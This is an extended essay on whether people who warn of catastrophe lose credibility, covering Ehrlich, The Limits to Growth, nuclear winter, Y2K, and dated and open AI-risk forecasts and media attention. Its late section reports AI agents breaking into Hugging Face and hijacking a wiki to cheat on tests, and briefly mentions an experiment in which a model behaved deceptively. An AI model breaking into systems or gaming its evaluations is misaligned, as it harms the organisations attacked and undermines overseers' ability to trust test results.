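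Ehrlich also lost a famous bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet that the prices of copper, nickel, tungsten, chromium and tin would fall over ten years, and Ehrlich, who expected scarcity, took the other side. All five fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Many people took the result as proof that Ehrlich was wrong about scarcity, but Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, found that he would have won most such bets over the preceding century. According to HumanProgress, a site sympathetic to Simon, they found that Ehrlich would have won in 61.2 per cent of 98 ten-year periods. The periods overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 98 separate tests. But because metals became cheaper in roughly four out of ten of them, one decade of falling prices was weak evidence against Ehrlich's view of scarcity.

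Ehrlich did lose credibility with people who already disliked his politics. Fox News' *'Population Bomb' author continues to warn threat of extinction is 'extraordinary high'* introduced him in 2023 as a "debunked biologist". Graham (2023), in *‘60 Minutes’ Peddles Fake News About Humans Overrunning Earth*, complained that Ehrlich's opening lines should have ended his status as an expert by the end of the 1970s, which is good evidence that they did not.

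### A forecast that people misremember

*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that Ó hÉigeartaigh chose as his example of a warning that came to look silly, is a different case, because its deadline of 2072 has not passed. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model called World3, which linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it under various assumptions. Truthdig's *Current Trends Follow Book Predicting Global Collapse* reproduces the team's conclusion that, if the trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", and the most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. The team also thought that early changes in policy, behaviour and technology could avert the decline.

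Many people remember *The Limits to Growth* as a failed prediction that resources would soon run out. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has written that the book was "spectacularly wrong" because it predicted that the world would run out of aluminium, copper, gold and nine other materials before 2013. Graham Turner, then at the Australian science agency CSIRO, disputed that reading in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), pointing out that the world economy was still growing in 2000 in every scenario. The Conversation, drawing on his review, traces the claim that the book predicted imminent depletion to an article in the *New York Times* book pages. The book's depletion figures came from the US Bureau of Mines, not from the team's own analysis.

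Other critics have tested figures that the book does contain. The team extended the growth rates of the time to explore how incomes might change by 2000, and stressed that the results were not predictions. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* compares them with what happened. The extrapolation gave Japan an income of $120,000 a head, when the actual figure was $46,000, and gave China $500, when the actual figure was $1,200. These errors are large, but despite its reputation for predicting collapse, the team had overestimated growth in Japan and the United States.

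Later comparisons with data have been more favorable to the book, but they prove less than its defenders suppose. Turner found that the figures for 1970 to 2000 most resembled a scenario that ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), found that newer data fitted two scenarios best, one ending in collapse and another in which technology softens the decline. But in both scenarios growth continues until about now. A model without any collapse would also predict that growth, so the match so far does little to show whether a collapse is coming.

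The more demanding test of the model, whether the collapse it projects will occur, has only just begun. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) fitted the model to recent data and still found a collapse beginning within about a decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than in the original. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, notes that the recalibrated curves implied a significant slump by 2025. The world economy grew that year, and the post notes that motor vehicle production did not fall as the curves implied.

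*The Limits to Growth* did not end its authors' careers. Donella Meadows, the lead author, won a MacArthur Fellowship in 1994, and her husband Dennis won the Japan Prize in 2009. But Turner writes that governments never adopted the fundamental changes the book recommended, which he thinks is "perhaps partly a result of sustained false statements" about it. He is right to be cautious, because a proposal to stop economic growth would have struggled even if everyone had described it accurately. For people who warn about AI, the book's history mostly illustrates Premise 1, that audiences hear a distant warning as a near one. The book looked a century ahead and stated its conditions explicitly, but people still assigned it a deadline and then declared that its prediction had failed.

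### Sagan and the oil fires

Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter, helped develop the theory of nuclear winter in 1983. The theory holds that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt the climate and agriculture of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer replied on ABC's *Nightline* that the smoke would stay low and rain would remove it within days.

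Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned for months. Under the plume, noon was as dark as night and temperatures fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia escaped the harm Sagan had predicted. He listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

Carl Sagan kept his audience after his failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires. He published *Pale Blue Dot* in 1994, and that year the US National Academy of Sciences gave him its medal for public service. Two years earlier, the academy had declined to elect him as a member. That vote is usually attributed to resentment of his fame, but the failed forecast was recent enough that it may have contributed.

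The theory probably lost more credibility than Sagan did. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor cites the Kuwait oil fires as evidence against it, along with the 2017 Canadian wildfires, whose smoke left the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. Both are weaker evidence than they sound. The oil fires were far smaller than a hundred burning cities, and the wildfire smoke did rise as sunlight heated it, which is one of the steps the theory requires. But Sagan had invited people to watch Kuwait, so it was reasonable for them to doubt the theory when the smoke there stayed low.

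It is hard to say how much this contributed to the public's loss of interest, because the Soviet Union dissolved the same year. Landau-Taylor himself thinks the end of the Cold War and the disarmament campaigns were the main reasons the subject left the news. It still received official attention in December 2024, when the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war.

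### A disaster averted and a clock without a date

The Y2K bug came from programs that stored years as two digits and so might read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, brought it to wide attention with a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies then spent, by most estimates, $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the whole thing had been a hoax.

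Both sides of the Y2K debate should have expected a quiet night, the warners because the repairs were finished and the sceptics because they thought the danger was small. The quiet night therefore gave listeners almost no reason to change their opinion of either side. Countries that did little to prepare provide better evidence. Italy and South Korea prepared less than the United States or Britain and also had few failures, so some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted, though both countries benefited from software that other people had fixed. Some faults did get through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States briefly lost data from spy satellites.

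The people who warned about Y2K were very successful in gaining access to officials, who listened to them and paid for what they asked. The harm came later and fell on other people. "Y2K" became shorthand for a technological panic, and commentators have used it against fears of AI ever since. Landau-Taylor's history of mistaken fears has a similar weakness. It includes urban smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as problems that industry proved able to solve. But most rich countries made the clean-up compulsory, as he also says, and somebody had to be alarmed enough to pass those laws.

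The Doomsday Clock avoids false alarms by never giving a date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published it since 1947, when it stood at seven minutes to midnight. The hands went back to 17 minutes in 1991 and stood at 85 seconds in January 2026. The announcement attracts news coverage every year. Palladium's writer calls the clock a way of "laundering the scientists' subjective feeling of doom", and nobody can check its setting against events. The Bulletin has kept its reach for 79 years, but it can never show that it was right. Yudkowsky has made a similar choice by refusing to give dates for the arrival of dangerous AI.

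### Larger samples

The best evidence that Ehrlich's career was not an exception comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, the experts gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, they did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome a one in three chance. Experts who explained the world through a single big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

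That doesn't mean errors make people famous. Journalists probably like confident people with simple stories, and such people are wrong more often. But if experts had lost invitations for being wrong, the most sought-after should have been the most accurate. Tetlock also recorded that many experts explained their failures by saying that the event had almost happened or that only their timing was off. Ehrlich did much the same in 2009 when he called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic".

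Few of Tetlock's questions concerned catastrophes. For *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The figures here come from their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the deadlines for 48 of the predictions had passed, and none of those 48 had come true. About 43 per cent of the 79 made no mention of uncertainty, and these appeared in more search results than those that mentioned it. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs.

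The release emphasizes that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out". Forecasts made before 2000 put it 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that failed were among the 68 made later. More than half of those 68 must have set deadlines of 20 years or less, and their average also includes some much longer ones. The pattern reflects a growing number of people willing to name a date within their own careers more than it does a deadline that keeps moving back.

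Rode and Fischbeck believe that repeated failures of this kind undermine trust in climate science. Their data can't show this, because they counted forecasts and search results and didn't ask people what they believed. The search results suggest that forecasts that leave out uncertainty tend to reach more people, although famous people such as Prince Charles, whom they identify as a repeat forecaster, would have attracted attention however they phrased their forecasts.

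### Do these fears follow a common course?

Landau-Taylor thinks people who publicly warn of catastrophe do lose credibility and audience. He says thinkers first describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on looser assumptions, which the careful thinkers spell out, but activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenarios without the caveats. The public gives the catastrophe "about twenty or thirty years to arrive" and then loses interest, without anyone announcing that the danger is over. He applies this account to fears of aerial bombing between the world wars, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and he expects fears about AI to follow the same pattern.

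The fate of *The Limits to Growth* supports the third step well. The last step rests on his impression of public mood, and he offers no polling for it. If he is right about the timing, though, his argument counts against the claim that the public will soon lose patience with people who warn about AI. The fear reached a mass public in 2023, so on his schedule most people would keep taking it seriously into the 2040s, at least 15 years after Ó hÉigeartaigh's embarrassed leaders lose patience in 2028.

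Landau-Taylor does not dismiss the AI warnings because of the earlier failures, as many readers will, and says that each danger needs judging on its technical merits. A shared style of publicity is little evidence about whether a particular mechanism works, and the physics of smoke has no bearing on how a machine behaves. The record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. A crude rule for things that have never happened, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance of a first success after *n* failures at one in *n* + 2. After 48 failures that is one in 50, which for an extinction warning would still be far more than enough to justify spending on prevention. The 2 per cent should not be taken as an estimate, because the rule treats the forecasts as equally plausible and independent of each other, which they plainly are not. But the 48 failures are not enough to justify ignoring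 the next warning without an argument about that warning itself.

The list is also one-sided because no one would survive to add a correct forecast of human extinction. That bias doesn't apply to Ehrlich's famines, which most of the world would have survived, or to the other feared catastrophes on the list that would not have killed everyone.

### Who paid for the failures

Ehrlich, Sagan and the Meadowses all kept a platform. One reason is that people who share a forecaster's underlying concern don't treat the date as the important part of the forecast. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* compares today's environmental prophets to the Adventists who kept waiting after the world failed to end in 1844, and quotes the critic Frank Kermode: "Apocalypse can be disconfirmed without being discredited." Opponents may still consider a failed prediction discredited, but they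 rarely decided which forecasters were invited to speak.

Failed forecasts also did some damage to the environmental cause. *The Vindication of a Public Scholar* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2009) described Ehrlich as the "whipping-boy of the anti-regulatory lobby", which used his failed famine predictions to argue against unrelated regulations. But it is easy to exaggerate how much such arguments achieved. In 1987, two years after the last of Ehrlich's famine deadlines, when *The Limits to Growth* already had a reputation for being wrong, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Earlier false alarms on other subjects did not stop governments from listening to the scientists who gave that warning, who could point to a measured hole in the ozone layer and an affordable remedy.

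All of this evidence comes from famous cases, which are a biased sample. We know what happened to Ehrlich because he stayed famous. A biologist who made the same forecast in 1968, then lost his newspaper column and went back to teaching, would not appear in histories of the subject. Warnings that came true are also left out, because people remember them as part of the disaster's history rather than as prophecies. A fair test would follow everyone who made such a forecast in a given year and compare them with similar people who made none. Rode and Fischbeck's 79 forecasts would be a reasonable starting point.

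The forecasters whose careers survived also had work or standing that did not depend on their forecasts. Ehrlich had tenure and his research on butterflies, and Sagan had planetary science. Among those warning about AI, Hinton is in much the same position, with a Nobel Prize that he would keep even if his forecast failed. Coxon is known to the public almost entirely for his warning, so these careers are a poor guide to how he would fare if it failed.

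## Which AI warnings have failed, and which are still open

Ehrlich named the decade in which the famines he predicted would come, so anyone could tell that he had been wrong. Critics who accuse people who warn about AI of the same mistake seldom say which forecast they mean. In December 2024 the columnist Kevin Roose moderated a panel at a *New York Times* business conference, released as DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He told the panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

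That complaint is fair against anyone who predicted that one of those systems would end the world, but it does little to discredit someone who thinks a far more capable system might do so in the 2030s.

### What counts as a failed warning

Critics apply the phrase "crying wolf" to four kinds of statement, and uneventful years count against some of them much more than others. A dated prediction fails if the date passes without the event. A probability over a period, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade, becomes only slightly less plausible as years pass without the event.

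*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim about superintelligence. The claim stays untested until somebody builds one, and releasing more chatbots doesn't change that. Proposals for precautions, such as a six-month pause in training, aren't forecasts. Someone can propose a pause because a small chance of disaster is worth avoiding, so a quiet year afterwards doesn't show that the proposal was foolish. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet observes that people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine, although the boy in the fable was lying.

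The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no year for a catastrophe. They include the open letter in March, the one-sentence statement in May, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

Conditional claims protect the people who make them from being proved wrong, and some critics object to that. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't provide the evidence for its title that a reader would expect. The three have a stake in the argument, since their own critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, but the objection has some force. A claim about a machine that nobody has built may still imply something about existing machines, for instance that AI systems will increasingly do things their makers did not intend. Stating such predictions in advance gives listeners something to check, so they don't have to rely on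 the argument alone.

### A search for refuted predictions

Around the time of Roose's panel, a writer who shares the warners' concern looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. The writer checked five published versions of the accusation, including one from Roose's podcast, and found no such prediction in any of them. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter. Several people replied with complaints about the AI safety movement, but in the writer's judgement nobody named a specific prediction that had failed.

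An open call on social media is a poor way to show that no failed predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate, and the writer alone decided which replies counted. A better audit would gather the warnings first and score them afterwards, as Rode and Fischbeck did for climate. The accusers' own lack of examples is more informative than the lack of examples from Twitter, because a critic who knew of a failed prediction would have had strong reason to link to it.

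The writer did concede some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed regulating AI models according to the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations as a possible threat to human existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers had not intended. Developers would have had to submit to outside audits and to halt or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download. The writer thought this limit was far too low but insisted that a proposal for regulation is not a prediction.

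StopAI, a protest group, is more like the boy in the fable. According to one reply, the group had claimed that every model above 10^23 operations risked sudden human extinction and had demanded that companies delete them all, then removed the claim from its website. The writer could not verify this. If the reply was accurate, Roose's complaint fits StopAI exactly, because each harmless release of a model that large was another test of the group's claim.

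In the discussion that followed, a researcher complained about a popular Twitter account that warns about AI. His team had set up an experiment in which a model behaved deceptively, and he thought the account's post implied that they had caught the model trying to escape in the real world. Another participant defended the post as a nearly word-for-word quotation with the context cut. Cutting the context often makes a careful finding sound alarming.

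The writer also thinks it will be fair to say that AI safety advocates cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035.

### What OpenAI feared about GPT-2

Critics often cite GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI supposedly thought too dangerous to release. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one. It listed the malicious uses it could imagine, which were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It did not mention extinction or losing control of the model. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

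Later accounts left out much of this caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers considered OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model a smart precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt.

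OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) left open the possibility of withholding the largest version if somebody misused the August one. Nobody appeared to misuse it, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives the minimal evidence of misuse as one reason for releasing the largest version. When OpenAI did so in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse but predicted that misuse would become more likely as such systems wrote more reliably and coherently.

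The precaution was probably unnecessary for GPT-2 itself. The prediction about later models has been more accurate, though not on every point. Marcus, who thinks the extinction warnings are overblown, now counts misinformation and cybercrime among the immediate problems of language models. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) acknowledges that the rise in AI-generated propaganda that Kokotajlo forecast in 2021 had not happened. OpenAI never warned that GPT-2 could cause extinction, so the case cannot count as a failed extinction warning.

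### Forecasts that missed

Some AI forecasts with specific dates have clearly failed, and most of those were about how fast AI would progress. *2025 in AI predictions* scores a list of dated forecasts. Elon Musk, who both builds AI and warns about it, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and the list rates this as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AI that could prove theorems as well as he could, but it did not.

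Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. McLau was wrong about the year and the company, but he was much closer than anyone who thought the idea absurd.

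People who warn of an AI catastrophe by a near date, such as 2027, must also expect AI to improve very quickly before then. A failed forecast of progress should therefore worry them, though it is not itself a false alarm about catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on AI tests. Their predictions about tests can fail years before their deadline for human-level AI.

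So far the results are mixed. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. One person assigned these grades, and he invited others to dispute them.

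### AI 2027 and its authors' own marks

The most closely watched of the dated warnings is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, in places month by month, how AI systems might automate AI research, set off an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In one of its two endings, an AI exterminates humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

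In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors did not mean the story as a simple prediction, but wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. He thought specific statements were worth making even when each was improbable, although vague ones are more likely to be true. When they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, so he thought events were about as likely to come later as sooner. According to a post by Kokotajlo, by publication the authors already expected the intelligence explosion later than 2027, which readers could hardly have known from the title alone.

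*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the group's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on quantifiable measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If the whole AI 2027 scenario ran at that pace, the intelligence explosion it predicted about 27 months after its publication would come after about 42 months, in the autumn of 2028.

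The forecasts erred in both directions. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, partly because a study finding that AI tools slowed them down had not yet come out. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's projections.

The authors also moved their dates. By January 2026 they expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, and had given no new date for extinction, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian report that draws on the *Guardian*. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives their revised estimate for AGI as 2029 to 2032. By November, Mother Jones reported, Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

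Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, even if sceptics can say that a date which moves twice in a year is useless. These forecasters also published enough numbers for other people to check their grades. A more serious limitation is that the grades cover the speed of progress but not the part of the scenario in which everyone dies, so *AI 2027* may turn out right about 2028 and still be wrong about the danger. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

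### The claims still open

The table sets out four prominent warnings and how they stood in early December 2026.

| Warner and date | Claim | When it falls due | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open, with the earliest date still to come |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in mid-2027; in one ending, extinction by mid-2030 | Mid-2027 for the explosion | Open, but running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when its authors graded it |
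| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2036 | Open, with almost no evidence yet from the passage of time |
| Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | End of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts | Open |

None of these warnings could have failed yet, so the fact that none has is little evidence in their favour. The time that has passed is also very little evidence about the two most recent, because a forecaster who spreads a 10 per cent risk evenly over ten years gives the first three months a 99.7 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe.

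Coxon's sentence combines a report of what his colleagues believe with a warning about what may happen. The report has held up well. Hubinger replied publicly that "Jacob is correct", and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed him, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). The warning is only that AI "could" kill everyone, so reaching the end of the decade without catastrophe would not strictly refute it, although most people would probably think it did.

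Coxon has since taken a bigger risk with his reputation, because people will be able to judge his latest remarks much sooner than Hubinger's. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", and told *Wired* that the consensus at Anthropic was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity".

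Roose's argument does not apply to either man's warning, because both said that the models already in use were not the danger. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". Hubinger, as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, thought the risk from present models was low and worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Companies could release harmless models every month until 2030 without contradicting them. Their warnings are therefore hard to refute, and the public will have little evidence of whether the danger is getting closer.

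### The case that the warners have already failed

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, thinks there is no need to wait to judge the forecasts. Marcus quoted him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in March 2026. Mock wrote that the forecasts of the "doomer community" had been "nearly without exception, wrong" because "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize". He thought the warners treated politics as predictable and politicians as reasonable people who would respond to careful arguments. He argued that they spent years describing machines that might escape their makers' control but never considered what the US government would do with AI after being told it was "the hinge of history".

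The passage that Marcus quotes names no catastrophe that was predicted to happen by March 2026 and didn't. If Mock means that the world has not followed the path the warners imagined, that is a looser judgement, and a reader can't count how many forecasts it covers or how many failed. His political point is more specific and more damaging, since warners who want their warnings to help need to predict how governments will react. But he overstates it, because much of the story in *AI 2027* is about governments and the rivalry between states.

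Marcus himself disputes the forecast that AGI is two or three years away. In notes from the summer of 2025, which he included in the piece, he wrote that language models invented facts, struggled with unfamiliar situations, and could not reliably tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess. He wrote that expecting all of this to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028, so the dispute was still unresolved in March 2026.

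Some of his supporting claims have aged badly. He wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention, and that he saw no evidence they could compete with scientists except at menial work such as completing lines of code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with these claims, even though a human mathematician shares the credit.

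Marcus still takes the danger seriously. He wants society to prepare for AGI even if it is 10 or 20 years away, and he fears that the early alarms will have produced "a boy-who cried-wolf situation" when it comes. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who disagrees with him about a good deal, shares his worry about the timing.

### What the 2026 break-ins support

The strongest evidence in the warners' favour came a few months after Marcus's piece, in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. According to LBC, Reuters revealed in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had also hijacked a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating in tests.

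These incidents support several of the claims behind earlier warnings of AI catastrophe. AI agents can break into real organisations without being told to. They may do so for something as minor as a test score, without any hostility to people, and a leading developer can fail to contain them. Anyone who dismissed these possibilities as science fiction should now think better of the people who expected them.

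How much more the listener should trust the warner depends on which sceptic the listener had believed. One sceptic might have thought AI too unreliable to do much by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this sceptic put the chance of such a break-in by the end of 2026 at 20 per cent and the warner put it at 60. After the break-ins, a listener who had trusted them equally should be 75 per cent confident in the warner's view. Another sceptic might have expected capable, badly supervised software to cause security breaches, and might also have said 60 per cent. The break-ins give the listener no reason to trust that sceptic less.

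The two incidents do not confirm the extinction warning, because neither shows that anyone will soon build a machine far more intelligent than people, that such a machine would kill everyone, or that nobody could stop it. People regained control both times. An optimist could take some comfort in that, since the failures came early, in systems still weak enough to contain.

Sceptics who make public forecasts face similar arguments about what would prove them wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that "nothing particularly scary" would happen by Christmas 2027, beyond the hype already present in 2025. Its author wanted to be able to gloat when the date came. Whether the attack on Hugging Face has already proved him wrong depends on what counts as "particularly scary". Coxon called such attacks "warning shots", but he also told CNN that today's models could at worst hack into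 something and damage infrastructure, because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

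## How editors and social media select catastrophe stories

Editors had to decide within hours whether to run Coxon's warning, which extended to the end of the decade, so they could not select it for its accuracy. Tetlock's study suggests that they seldom select experts for accuracy either, since the experts most in demand with the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. A warner's reach depends more on whether the warning makes a good story, so years without a catastrophe need not reduce it.

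### What makes a warning news

Editors want something new, and "AI could kill us all" was not new even in 2023, so a warning of that kind usually needs an event, such as a resignation, an open letter or an accident, to get coverage. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), observed that a dramatic event sets off a surge of coverage, which then declines unless further events keep journalists interested.

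The speaker's standing also matters. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a fierce critic of the warnings, could laugh at tabloid headlines about psycho chatbots in her 2023 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, but she objected when prestigious outlets joined in. The *New York Times* had printed a warning by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, and *Time* had printed Yudkowsky's. Coxon was 27 and almost unknown, but he had worked for both companies he accused, so journalists could present him as a witness.

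Conflict also helps, because journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus, as Hayes noted. Coxon's accusations against his employer provided conflict, but his story also gained from an unexpected agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the affair, takes its title from that remark.

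Finally, an editor has to guess how many people will click or watch. On social media, ranking software replaces much of this guesswork by showing a post to some users and, if enough respond, to many more. A story that passes all these tests still needs a follow-up. Coxon's story had several in its first week, because colleagues, politicians and then Amodei replied to him.

### Why interest fades

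In *Up and down with ecology*, the best-known account of how the public loses interest, Downs (1972) argued that attention to most American domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first a bad situation exists and perhaps alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic event makes people suddenly alarmed, but also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others find the subject so threatening that they avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for attention. In the last stage the problem drifts out of view, though interest sometimes revives.

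In this account, people who issue warnings can lose their audience without making a mistake. The public stops paying attention even though the problem is still largely unsolved and nobody has shown that the alarm was false. The tenth alarming story may attract less attention because it repeats what people already know, and because they now see more clearly what they would have to give up to act on it.

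Downs thought that problems that have been through the cycle usually get more attention than those the public has yet to discover, and that the agencies and programmes set up at the height of concern tend to survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), an empirical test of the cycle, found that organisational activity peaks during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. Someone who issues a warning may therefore have only a short time to achieve something, but what they achieve can outlast the public's interest.

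The theory fits some subjects better than others. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of the article, points out that economic conditions are a perennial worry in Gallup's surveys of the most important problems, while most other concerns rise and fall. Downs named three features of a problem likely to go through the cycle: most people do not suffer from it directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

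Human extinction from AI has the first two features. It would kill everyone but has hurt nobody so far, and both the companies and their customers benefit from the technology. Whether it has the third is less clear, because the end of the world is an exciting idea but there is nothing to film. The thinning of the ozone layer became big news when satellite images showed a hole, some years after chemists had predicted the damage. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have drawn attention to AI in a similar way, by giving journalists an event to report rather than only an argument.

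### Do frightening stories attract people?

The website Upworthy, famous for its clickbait, used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random and counting the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained data from 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 headlines, and used 12,448 trials in their main analysis. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. On average, 139 of every 10,000 people shown a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word added about three clicks.

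The headlines in each trial all led to the same story, so the experiment shows that gloomy wording attracts readers, but not that they prefer stories about disasters. The researchers had expected fearful words to attract clicks, but headlines with more of them got slightly fewer, while headlines with more sad words got slightly more. *Negativity drives online news consumption* suggests that fear may influence what people share more than what they read, because sharing is public and reading is private.

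Novelty may have mattered much more than wording. Increasing the share of negative words in a headline by one standard deviation raised the odds of a click by 1.5 per cent. Publishing a headline one standard deviation later in Upworthy's history lowered the odds by about 27 per cent. Upworthy's audience may have changed over those years, but the researchers suspect that its style worked best while readers found it new, which is close to what Downs would have expected.

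In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) used 43,932 headlines from the same archive. They report that negative words and words that bring group identity to mind each add to a headline's appeal. An accusation that a few companies are gambling with everybody else's lives contains some negative language and some identity language.

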